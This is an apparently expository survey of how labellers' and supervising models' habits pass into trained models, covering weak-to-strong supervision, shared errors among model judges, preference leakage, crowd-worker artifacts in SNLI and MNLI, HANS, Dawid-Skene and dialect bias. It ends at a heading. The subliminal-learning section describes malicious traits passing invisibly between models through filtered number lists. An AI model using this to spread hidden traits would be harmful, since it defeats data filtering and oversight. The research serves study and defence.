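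Results were worst for reward modelling, where the student was trained on a weaker model's predictions of which of two ChatGPT answers a person preferred. It usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Burns and colleagues did not explain why this task was so much harder, and they did not train a policy on the reward models.

The students also learned their supervisors' mistakes. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy against the correct labels often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires correct labels. Using the weak labels to choose when to stop gave only about a third of this improvement, because those labels contain the same mistakes.

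To discourage copying, Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards the student for trusting its own predictions:

(1 − α) · CE(student, weak label) + α · CE(student, student's own hardened prediction)

CE is the cross-entropy loss, α is now a weight that rises to at most 0.75 during training, and hardening turns a probability into a yes or no. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this confidence loss raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The loss helps when the student already represents the task better than its supervisor does. For reward modelling, the best method was to train the student first on the text of the conversations and answers, without preferences, which added 10 to 20 points.

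Experiments that use weak models in place of human labellers may underestimate how much a model would copy human errors. Larger students copied their supervisors' errors less than smaller ones did, perhaps because a small model's mistakes are hard for a large model to predict. Human mistakes should be easier to predict, because language models train on enormous amounts of human writing.

### Tests with systematic errors

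Burns and colleagues tested whether the kind of error matters when the labels are equally accurate. In one experiment, the supervisor and student were both simple classifiers using features from the same language model, but the supervisor saw only some of the features. The student could therefore imitate the supervisor exactly, and it was hardly more accurate. When they replaced the supervisor's errors with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. They also combined both kinds of error by randomly flipping some labels from a supervisor with 300 features. The student was then about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, so training had removed the random noise and kept the systematic errors.

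In another experiment, every question included a sentence that gave away the weak label, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?", so imitating the label was trivial. Average recovery fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. This is an extreme case, but it shows that the confidence loss gives little protection against an error that is very easy for the student to learn.

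Later experiments used more natural habits. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) used image datasets in which the background usually predicts the correct label, such as waterbirds photographed over water. Exceptions, such as waterbirds on land, form the minority group. A teacher that sees few exceptions learns to rely on the background and passes the habit on through its labels. Liu and colleagues varied the share of exceptions separately in the teacher's training data and in the images it labelled for the student.

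The student's advantage over the teacher tended to shrink as the two shares moved apart, and in the mathematical model it could disappear even with unlimited labels. When the teacher was biased, giving the student a more balanced set of images reduced its advantage, which is surprising because collecting more varied data is normally good advice. A likely reason is that the biased teacher labels all the images and mislabels many of the exceptions, so a set with more exceptions contains more wrong labels.

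A positive gain in these experiments means only that the student did better than a biased teacher, so the student may still have much of the bias. Liu and colleagues improved their students by retraining them on the examples they were most confident about, with a loss that penalises confident disagreement with a label less severely. Average accuracy rose in 67 of 70 comparisons. On the bird images, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose by 21% in relative terms. With a biased teacher, however, part of the benefit came from leaving out exceptions. This removes wrong labels, but also examples that could have taught the student about unusual cases.

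Theoretical results are consistent with this. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student from the teacher's accuracy and how well the teacher's confidence matches it, and warns against training too long on the teacher's labels. Li and Cai show that, for the simple linear students they analyse, a teacher's overall error is a poor measure of its usefulness, because the student inherits only the errors it can represent. In their example, two sets of teachers both have an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. In simulations, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread equally in all directions and 0.34 when they were structured. All their experiments are synthetic, so they don't show how large the difference is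 in practice.

Li and Cai also find that a developer choosing how to weight m teachers needs clean labels to estimate at most m − 1 quantities, however complex the student is. But the weights add up to one, so no weighting reduces an error that all the teachers share.

### Language models as labellers

Developers now use language models to write training answers and to choose between them, which can spread a single annotator's preferences across an entire dataset. A preference for grand closing sentences affects about 2% of the comparisons if one rater in fifty has it, but all of them if one model with that preference labels everything. Asking the same model five times and taking a majority vote removes some of the randomness in its answers but doesn't remove the preference.

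Using several models as labellers helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, found that the mistakes of different language models become more similar as the models become more capable, and that a strong student model gains more from a weak supervisor whose knowledge complements its own. Guneet Kohli (2026) estimates that a panel of nine model judges is equivalent to about two independent votes. Like keyword rules, models can share mistakes, so a method that counts their labels as independent will be overconfident.

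Grading can also be biased when one model writes the training data and the same model or a related one grades the result. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this preference leakage in a paper of that title. They trained student models on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had the same three models judge the students against each other. The judges tended to favour students trained on their own answers. The bias also appeared when the judge and the writer belonged to the same model family, or when one was descended from the other.

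The judges were poor at recognising their own students' answers when asked directly, so the bias probably doesn't depend on deliberate favouritism. A simpler explanation is that the student picks up its teacher's style and the judge, which has the same style, rates it highly. The effect was stronger on subjective questions, where style can influence the verdict more. Preference leakage makes a habit hard to notice because the same preferences shape both the training data and the test. A judge from an unrelated model family is a better check, but it may still miss the habit if both families share those preferences.

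### Habits that pass through unrelated data

In all these cases, a person could in principle find the habit by reading the labels or the answers. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a model's traits can also spread without a visible trace. They instructed a model to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and removed everything that wasn't a plain list of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the original model chose owls about 12% of the time, and the trained copy chose them more than 60% of the time.

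Harmful traits spread in the same way. One teacher became broadly malicious after training on insecure code. Students trained on its number lists gave harmful answers to ordinary questions in almost 10% of cases, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

The transfer depended on the teacher and the student sharing a base model, the starting point from which developers make different versions. Number lists from a version of GPT-4.1 nano did not pass the trait to a student built on Qwen, another company's model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which share a starting point, did influence each other.

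A short calculation shows why this matters. Let the teacher's parameters differ from the shared starting point by a small change d, such as the one that made it fond of owls. On an input x, this changes its outputs by approximately J_x · d, where the matrix J_x records how each parameter affects each output. A student at the starting point that takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs, under a squared-error loss, changes its own parameters in proportion to

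Σ J_xᵀ · J_x · d

The part of this step along d is proportional to Σ |J_x · d|², which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any inputs, including number lists, therefore moves the student in the teacher's direction or, at worst, perpendicular to it. The argument doesn't apply to a student with a different starting point, because its J_x is different and the change d has no particular meaning for it. The proof covers only a single small step, but the effect also appeared in experiments with full training runs.

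Removing suspicious examples can't block this kind of transfer, because no individual list of numbers is suspicious. Choosing a student with a different base model blocked it in most of the experiments. But that would not stop the transfer of habits such as using numbered lists or flattery, which any student can learn from the text itself.

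## Habits of crowd workers who write the examples

In the cases so far, annotators chose labels for existing items. For many language datasets, developers instead give crowd workers a label and pay them to write an item that fits it. A model can then learn the workers' writing habits even if every label is correct.

### How workers wrote SNLI

Natural language inference is the task of deciding what a premise, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", implies about a second sentence, called the hypothesis. The label is entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true, contradiction if it makes the hypothesis definitely false, and neutral if the hypothesis might be true.

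About 2,500 workers on Mechanical Turk produced 570,152 such pairs for the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015, *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*). A worker read the caption of a photograph, without seeing the photograph, and wrote one sentence for each label. For the caption about the two dogs, the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of an entailed sentence, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as a neutral one and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a contradiction.

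Bowman and colleagues then had four more workers label each of about 57,000 pairs. In 91% of these pairs, the majority label matched the one the writer had intended. For a caption describing a man inspecting a uniform, the writer's contradiction was "The man is sleeping", and all five annotators correctly labelled it a contradiction. But if many workers contradict captions by saying that someone is sleeping, the word "sleeping" becomes a clue to the label.

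Suppose workers use "sleeping" in 3% of the contradictions they write, but in only 0.2% of the entailed sentences and 0.2% of the neutral ones. (These rates are invented.) The three labels are equally common, so Bayes' rule gives

p(contradiction | "sleeping") = 3 / (3 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 88%

This calculation contains no labelling errors, so the transition matrix for the data would be the identity matrix, and methods that model label noise would have nothing to correct. The habit affects p(item | label), the distribution of sentences that workers write for a given label. The word "sleeping" is an annotation artifact, a feature that predicts the label only because of how people produced the data.

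### Predicting the label without the premise

If workers wrote without such habits, the label would be hard to predict from the hypothesis alone. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, tested this by training fastText, a simple text classifier that uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words, on the hypotheses only. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label.

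They also tested MNLI, a successor to SNLI whose premises come from fiction, letters, telephone conversations and other sources. The classifier scored 53.9% on test pairs from the same sources as the training data and 52.3% on pairs from new sources, compared with about 35% for guessing. The wider range of subjects weakened the clues but did not remove them.

Each label had its own telltale words, and most of them suggest a quick way of writing the sentence:

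| Label | Telltale words | Probable method |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | animal, instrument, outdoors, some, at least | Replace a detail with something vaguer |
| Neutral | tall, sad, popular, first, because | Add a plausible detail or a motive |
| Contradiction | nobody, no, never, nothing, sleeping, cat | Deny the scene or swap in something incompatible |

"Cat" is probably on the list because so many of the photographs show dogs. No single word is very common, so the classifier's accuracy came from many small habits. Length was another clue. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words, counting punctuation marks as words, were neutral, presumably because workers made hypotheses neutral by adding details, which made them longer.

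To find out whether ordinary models benefited from these clues, Gururangan and colleagues split the test pairs into an "easy" set, which the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and a "hard" set, which it had mislabelled. Three of the best models of the time, all trained on complete pairs, scored 85% to 87% on the whole SNLI test, 92% to 93% on the easy pairs and 69% to 73% on the hard ones. On MNLI, the best of the three fell from 77% overall to 64% on the hard pairs.

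Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models relied heavily on artifacts. The drop is consistent with that, although the hard pairs may also be harder for other reasons. A model that followed only the classifier's clues would have got every hard pair wrong, so these models must also have used other information.

A second group found the same weakness independently. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on only the hypotheses from ten datasets. On six of them, it beat the strategy of always guessing the most common label. Its accuracy on SNLI was 69%, twice that of guessing. In SNLI, they counted 108 uses of "sleeping", 88% of them in contradictions, and 52 uses of "Nobody", all in contradictions.

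Workers wrote hypotheses to fit a label for only two of the ten datasets, SNLI and MNLI, and these showed the largest relative gains. For five others, people only judged existing pairs, and the network did no better than guessing on three of these. The remaining three datasets were converted automatically from older data. On one of them the network scored 87%, against 65% for guessing, but largely because it had learned facts about the world, such as that experts are sentient and campaigns are not. On another it seems to have detected ungrammatical sentences, which automatic word replacement had produced mostly under one label. A high hypothesis-only score therefore doesn't prove that crowd workers had a habit, although the telltale words in SNLI make that explanation much more convincing for that dataset.

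### Where the workers' habits came from

Some of the workers' habits resemble the example in their instructions. SNLI's example, about dogs, uses the words "animals" and "outdoors", leaves out the number of dogs, and makes the neutral sentence by adding a purpose, "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues thought the example had probably influenced the workers, but they did not test this by collecting new sentences with a different example.

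Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied this kind of copying in 14 other datasets, most of them for question answering. For each dataset, they identified the most common word pattern in the examples shown to workers and counted how often it appeared in the workers' own items. On average, the pattern appeared in 73% of the instruction examples and 61% of the workers' items. In Quoref, a dataset of questions that require working out whom or what a text refers to, about 36% of the examples asked for a name in much the same words, and so did about 59% of the workers' questions.

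Some repetition is natural, since "how long" is an obvious way to ask about duration. Parmar and colleagues therefore asked ten graduate students in language processing to write questions from two sets of instructions, one with examples and one without. The students used "how long" in 68% of the duration questions they wrote with examples and 38% of those they wrote without. For Quoref's pattern, the figures were 32% and 8%. Ten students are a small sample and may not behave like paid crowd workers, but the differences are large. They suggest that a developer who writes a few similar examples can create the same habit in thousands of workers.

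These patterns also affect what a model learns. In DROP, a dataset of questions that require arithmetic, 70% of the examples in the workers' instructions asked "how many" yards, points, touchdowns or the like. A model trained only on questions with this pattern scored 76 out of 100 on test questions with the pattern and 32 on those without it. When trained on the full dataset, which also has many questions without the pattern, it scored 76 and 79.

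Instructions can't explain every habit, however. The example in SNLI's instructions doesn't mention sleeping. Poliak and colleagues point out that most captions describe an activity that a sleeping person can't be doing. A worker who has to write three sentences for every caption can save a lot of thought by reusing the same trick.

### HANS, a test of three shortcuts

Workers can also save effort by deleting words from the premise to write an entailed sentence. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses consisted entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the neutral and contradictory ones. So when all the words in a hypothesis come from the premise, the label is entailment about 96% of the time. A classifier that reads only the hypothesis can't use this clue, because finding it requires comparing the two sentences.

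In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a test called HANS to find out whether models had learned to rely on word overlap between premise and hypothesis. It targets three shortcuts that lead a model to answer "entailment" too readily. With the lexical overlap shortcut, the model accepts any hypothesis made of the premise's words, in any order. With the subsequence shortcut, it accepts any unbroken run of words from the premise. With the constituent shortcut, it accepts any complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause.

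For each shortcut, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, or 30,000 in all. A model that follows the shortcuts should score nearly 100% on the entailed pairs and nearly 0% on the others, while a model that guesses should score 50% on both.

They trained four models on MNLI. The best was BERT, then among the leading language models, which scored 84% on MNLI's own test. Its results on HANS were very different:

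| Shortcut | A pair for which it fails | BERT on entailed pairs | BERT on non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

The other three models scored between 1% and 11% on the non-entailed pairs. BERT got every pair wrong when the hypothesis only swapped the subject and the object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

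The sentences are somewhat unnatural, and crowd workers averaged only 76% on a sample of them, while three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers did equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs, so they weren't using the shortcuts.

MNLI has few training examples that would steer a model away from the lexical overlap shortcut. Of its 392,702 training pairs, 2,158 fit the shortcut and 261 contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis leaves out, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could handle them with a second crude rule about negation. That leaves 128 pairs from which a model could learn that word order matters. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to the training data, BERT scored 100% on every part of the test, which shows that it could learn the distinction but that training on MNLI alone had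 not required it.

The link between these results and the workers' habits is plausible but less direct. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) suggests that workers overused the premise's words to save effort. But word overlap is also real evidence of entailment in ordinary language, and nobody knows how often the exceptions would occur in text not written for a dataset.

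### Whether models use the shortcuts available to them

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, objected to the common reading of a high hypothesis-only score as evidence that models trained on complete pairs use a shortcut in the data. The score shows that the shortcut exists, but the hypothesis-only classifier is a different model and had no premise to use.

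To test a full model directly, researchers selected SNLI pairs that a simpler model had labelled correctly, in most cases probably with the help of artifacts. They rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed, and left the hypothesis alone. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted a premise set in a green field. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara. This premise entails the hypothesis, but any clue in the hypothesis's wording still points to contradiction.

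RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, had trained on the complete SNLI pairs. It labelled about 73% of 300 edited pairs correctly, whereas a model that relied on the hypothesis alone would have got nearly all of them wrong. Srikanth and Rudinger write that accuracy was consistently above 70%, but in their own results it was only 42% when the edit changed the label from neutral to entailment. Neutral hypotheses tend to contain an added detail, and RoBERTa may have kept treating that detail as unsupported even after the premise confirmed it.

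*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023), a larger study, reached a more mixed conclusion. The researchers replaced each premise with one chosen at random from another pair. The new premise usually has nothing to do with the hypothesis, so a model that answered "entailment" or "contradiction" before should switch to "neutral". Models trained on RTE, an older and smaller inference dataset with weaker hypothesis clues, changed their answer at least 97% of the time. Models trained on MNLI did so only 47% to 82% of the time, depending on the model.

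Elazar and colleagues also found support for the objection. In reading comprehension, models given only part of the input scored very well, yet models trained on the full input almost always responded when part of it changed. A partial-input model's score was therefore a poor guide to how a model trained on the full input would behave.

HANS avoids the objection because it tests the full model on pairs where the shortcut and the correct answer differ. BERT clearly used word overlap. This fits Srikanth and Rudinger's finding that models take the premise into account, since a model must read both sentences to measure overlap. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that a model could even pass the test with random premises by relying on overlap, because an unrelated premise shares few words with the hypothesis.

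HANS doesn't show that a model will always use a shortcut in its training data. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) compared versions of BERT that had similar scores on MNLI, and their accuracy on the non-entailed pairs for lexical overlap ranged from 5% to 55%. MNLI contains so few exceptions to the overlap shortcut that its test can hardly distinguish a model that relies on overlap from one that doesn't, and which kind a developer gets seems to depend on chance differences in training. However, *UNMASK* (2026) also found low scores when it repeated the ordinary training of BERT, with average accuracy between 1% and 10% on the three kinds of non-entailed pairs.

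### Current language models

Larger models can still learn these habits from the same data. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites an earlier finding that GPT-3 did about as well on HANS as the much smaller RoBERTa after both had trained on MNLI.

Most people now give language models instructions without first training them on a dataset like MNLI. Elazar and colleagues tested GPT-3 this way. With no examples in its instructions, it changed its answer for 93% of the random premises. With nine MNLI examples, it changed its answer for only 62%, although its accuracy on MNLI's own test improved. It may have picked up the workers' habits from those nine examples, or the examples may have made it more willing to answer "entailment" or "contradiction" in general.

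In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight newer models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, on pairs that none of them could have seen in training. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses for premises taken from new Wikipedia text. They wrote some in the style of MNLI, with MNLI pairs as examples, and others under instructions that ruled out the best-known clues, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers checked the labels. The eight models labelled 98% to 100% of the MNLI-style pairs correctly and 93% to 98% of the others, so they didn't need those clues.

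Talman and Chatzikyriakidis then deleted every noun, which often makes a pair impossible for a person to judge. They measured how much of its advantage over guessing each model kept:

(accuracy without nouns − chance) / (normal accuracy − chance)

With three labels, a model that falls from 90% to 70% keeps about 65% of its advantage over random guessing. All eight models kept more of their advantage on the MNLI-style pairs (50% to 75%) than on the pairs without clues (37% to 57%). A second test, on seven of the models, deleted everything except nouns and verbs. This removed words such as "not" and "never", which carry many of MNLI's clues. The models then kept less of their advantage on the MNLI-style pairs (42% to 59%) than on the others (62% to 74%).

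The models could therefore exploit the habits of MNLI's crowd workers even in sentences that other language models had written to imitate those workers. The comparison is imperfect because most pairs were checked by only one volunteer and the hypotheses without clues were longer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also didn't test the word-overlap shortcuts that HANS targets. Srikanth and Rudinger's objection applies here too, because a model that relies on clues when the nouns are missing may not do so when it can read the whole sentence.

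## Differences between annotators, and what combining their labels removes

Many workers shared the writing habits found in SNLI and MNLI. Individual workers also have their own habits, which matter most when a few people write much of a dataset.

### Recognising who wrote an example

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, looked for such habits in three datasets written by crowd workers. OpenBookQA has about 5,500 multiple-choice science questions from 84 workers, one of whom wrote 24% of them. CommonsenseQA has about 11,100 questions from 132 workers, and MNLI has about 400,000 sentence pairs from 380 workers.

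They first trained BERT with and without a writer ID in front of each example. The ID raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, although the CommonsenseQA gain could be due to chance. Because the ID contains no science or logic, it can help only if the link between an example's wording and its answer differs from writer to writer.

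Models don't normally receive such a code, but they can sometimes identify the writer from the text. Geva and colleagues trained BERT to recognise examples by each dataset's five most prolific writers. They measured this with the F1 score, which reaches 1 only if the model finds all of a writer's examples and attributes no one else's to that writer. The scores were 0.76 to 0.91 on CommonsenseQA and 0.8 for the most prolific OpenBookQA writer, but below 0.5 on MNLI.

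Developers usually split a dataset at random, so the training and test sets contain examples by the same workers. Geva and colleagues tested BERT on examples written by groups of five less prolific workers, and left those workers' examples out of the training data. For all five groups on OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on random test sets of the same size. Each group had written only about 45 to 130 questions, so the individual figures are rough. On CommonsenseQA and MNLI, accuracy fell for some groups and rose for others.

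A low score might only mean that a worker writes hard questions. To check, Geva and colleagues held out all the examples of one prolific worker, then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of them into the training set while keeping the set's size constant. Training on a few of the worker's examples shouldn't make hard questions much easier, but it could expose the model to the worker's habits. Accuracy on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA quickly rose by 10 to 20 points for every worker tested. Some of that gain may come from shared subject matter rather than style.

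On MNLI the extra examples made almost no difference, which suggests that its writers differed mainly in how hard their examples were. Geva and colleagues attribute the weaker effect to MNLI's size and its more even division of work. But MNLI still contains the habits that most of its writers share. A model that has learned to associate "nobody" with contradiction will do well on examples from a new writer who uses the word in the same way. Testing on new writers, as Geva and colleagues recommend, therefore exposes only the habits that those writers don't share.

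### Estimating each annotator's errors

When several annotators label the same items, a developer can compare them directly. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a way to do this for patient records, where nobody knew the true answers. Snorkel's label model applies similar reasoning to rules that assign labels.

The Dawid-Skene method gives each annotator a confusion matrix θ, which is a transition matrix for one person, with θ[k, j] as the probability of label j for true class k. The method also estimates π_k, the share of items in class k. It starts from a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and then alternates between two steps. In one step, it compares each annotator's labels with the current guess to estimate the matrices. In the other, it uses the matrices to revise the guess for each item:

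p(class k) ∝ π_k · θ_1[k, label from annotator 1] · θ_2[k, label from annotator 2] · …

In an invented example, annotators A, B and C sort 1,000 comments, of which 200 are offensive and 800 harmless. A and B are each right 90% of the time on both kinds. C is strict and labels all the offensive comments "offensive", along with half of the harmless ones. If their errors are independent, a majority vote gets 82 comments wrong. Most of these are harmless comments that C and one other annotator called offensive.

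The majority vote calls 278 comments offensive. Comparing each annotator with that vote gives the first estimates:

| Majority label | A says "offensive" | B says "offensive" | C says "offensive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 80.6% | 80.6% | 98.6% |
| Harmless | 5.0% | 5.0% | 45.2% |

C's strictness already shows in the second row. Now take a comment that A and C call offensive and B calls harmless:

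offensive: 0.278 · 0.806 · 0.194 · 0.986 ≈ 0.043

harmless: 0.722 · 0.050 · 0.950 · 0.452 ≈ 0.015

The probability that the comment is offensive is 0.043 / (0.043 + 0.015), or 74%, whereas the majority vote treated it as certain. The next round starts from the revised probabilities and lowers this comment's to 65%. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure", and the probability eventually settles at 33%, so the final label is "harmless". By then the estimated matrices match the annotators' real error rates, and the number of wrong labels has fallen from 82 to 42.

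A predictable bias therefore does little harm, because the method can correct for it. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, point out that on a yes-or-no question, an annotator who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right. An annotator who says "yes" 90% of the time whatever the truth has no effect on the result. In their numerical example, two annotators choose one category and a third chooses another, but the third annotator's choice gets a probability of 89% because that annotator is more accurate and the category is four times as common.

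*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends Dawid-Skene when annotators label the same items and have different error patterns. Simulations support this. With three labels per item and errors that depended on the class, Dawid-Skene recovered 88.1% of the true labels in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), compared with 79.4% for majority voting. It also handled a mixture of strict and lenient annotators better than majority voting in *STABLEVAL* (2026). Real annotators may fit the method's assumptions less well than simulated ones.

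### When most annotators share the habit

The Dawid-Skene model assumes that annotators make errors independently of one another, given an item's true label, and that the item affects their answers only through that label, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains. A habit that annotators share violates both assumptions.

Suppose 100 of the 800 harmless comments are in a dialect that B and C don't know well, and both label all of these "offensive". Nobody makes any other mistake, and A, who speaks the dialect, labels all 1,000 comments correctly. The majority vote now calls 300 comments offensive. Compared with that vote, B and C are perfect and A misses a third of the offensive comments. For each disputed comment, the calculation gives

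offensive: 0.3 · 1/3 · 1 · 1 = 0.1

harmless: 0.7 · 1 · 0 · 0 = 0

so further rounds change nothing. The only annotator who was always right gets the worst rating, and a developer who used these ratings to choose annotators would dismiss A first.

An extension called GLAD also estimates how difficult each item is, but this doesn't solve the problem. When every annotator makes the same mistake on an item, their labels agree and the item looks easy. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a case in which annotators marking names in text tended to miss the same hard-to-recognise names, which raised their agreement.

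Language models share errors to a greater extent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine of them on 1,000 MNLI pairs, with the majority verdict of 100 people as the correct answer. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. Dawid-Skene got 70.7% of the pairs right, slightly less than the 72.0% of a plain majority vote. Kohli's estimate that such a panel is worth about two independent votes comes from φ, the average correlation between two judges' errors:

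effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

For k = 9 judges and φ = 0.391, this gives 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6. Across three datasets, panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. But the human majority defined the correct answer, so a habit that most people share can't count as an error in this comparison.

*JABER* (2026) proposes quality control that treats agreement as evidence of either a correct label or a shared bias, and updates how likely each is as new judgements arrive. This avoids false confidence, but distinguishing the two requires labels from a more reliable source, as it does when rules share an error.

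### Dialect and offensive-language labels

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) describes a real case like the dialect example. The researchers studied two collections of tweets, about 25,000 and 100,000, that crowd workers had labelled for offensive or abusive language. They used a word-based detector to estimate the probability that each tweet was in African American English (AAE), a dialect common among Black Americans but not limited to them. This probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the second.

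Some of this may reflect how researchers chose the tweets. The first collection started from a list of 1,000 hate-speech terms. To find out whether the labelling itself contributed, Sap and colleagues had new workers label 1,351 tweets under different instructions. With ordinary instructions, workers said that AAE tweets could offend someone in 42.5% of their judgements. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions pointed out the dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. The workers, three quarters of whom were white, may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. But the tweets were the same in all three conditions, so at least some of the original "offensive" labels depended on what workers knew or considered about the dialect.

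Classifiers trained on the original labels learned the association. The classifier for the first collection wrongly labelled 46.3% of non-offensive AAE tweets offensive, compared with 9.0% of non-offensive tweets in English more typical of white users. The annotators had not labelled these tweets offensive, so the classifier applied the association more widely than they had. Its overall accuracy did not reveal this disparity, since it was higher on AAE tweets (94%) than on the others (88%), presumably because so many AAE tweets in the collection were labelled offensive.

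On a separate collection of tweets, both classifiers gave AAE tweets about twice the average probability of being offensive or abusive. Sap and colleagues treat this as bias because they assume that tweets in different dialects are equally toxic on average. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found the same tendency in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets (*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, 2019).

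It is unclear whether hiring annotators of different races would solve the problem. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 people rated 15 posts and answered questions about their beliefs. White and Black participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts. The higher participants scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they rated posts that expressed prejudice against Black people (a correlation of −0.57). The same scale had a correlation of only 0.09 with rating AAE posts as racist. In a second experiment, 173 people rated 571 posts, and conservative participants rated AAE posts as somewhat more offensive.

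The researchers also compared these ratings with the scores of Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on the racist-beliefs scale and at 0.17 with the ratings of people who scored low. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers call this part of the work a pilot.

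Annotators can also read a post the same way and still label it differently. In HateXplain, a dataset of hateful and offensive posts, annotators highlighted the words behind their decisions. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that the highlighted words overlapped about as much when two annotators chose different labels (0.59, where 1 means identical words) as when they agreed (0.57). This suggests that they had different thresholds for applying a label, rather than that some read carelessly. It is weaker evidence that they read carefully, because someone who reacts to a slur and ignores the rest of the post would highlight the slur too.

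### Models that predict each annotator

*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) gives a technical reason to train a model on each annotator's labels separately instead of on the majority label. Suppose different groups of annotators label two posts that contain the same phrase. If most of the first group find the phrase offensive and most of the second don't, the posts get opposite majority labels, even though every annotator was consistent. Combining the labels makes stable differences between people look like random noise.

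The study compared three designs, all built on BERT. The first trains a complete model for each annotator, which takes a lot of computation. The second is a single model with one output per annotator. The third, called multi-task, also shares most of the network but trains a separate final layer for each annotator. To produce one answer, each design takes a majority vote of the labels it predicts for the annotators. The data were about 27,700 posts labelled for hate speech by 18 annotators and about 54,000 labelled for six emotions by 82. Most posts had labels from only three to five people.

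The multi-task model did as well as or better than ordinary training on majority labels in all seven tasks. Disagreement among the labels it predicted for each annotator also tracked real disagreement better than standard measures of uncertainty did, so a developer could use it to choose which posts to send for human review. But the predicted vote includes all 18 or 82 annotators, so a habit that most of them share will still determine the majority label.

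Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, instead gave each annotator an embedding, learned during training, to represent that person's tendencies. They also tried a second embedding based on the person's labels for other items. These additions improved results on six of eight datasets. In the emotion data, one model's accuracy at predicting individual labels rose from 63% to 70%. Simply putting the annotator's code in front of the text made predictions worse, although it had helped Geva and colleagues. This may be because Geva's workers had written the text, so their codes helped explain its wording.

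Models of this kind need enough labels from each person, and Deng and colleagues tested theirs only on annotators who also appeared in the training data. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reduces the number of labels needed from each person by grouping annotators who tend to agree and modelling each group. This was more accurate than using majority labels or modelling every annotator separately.

### Whether disagreement is noise or information

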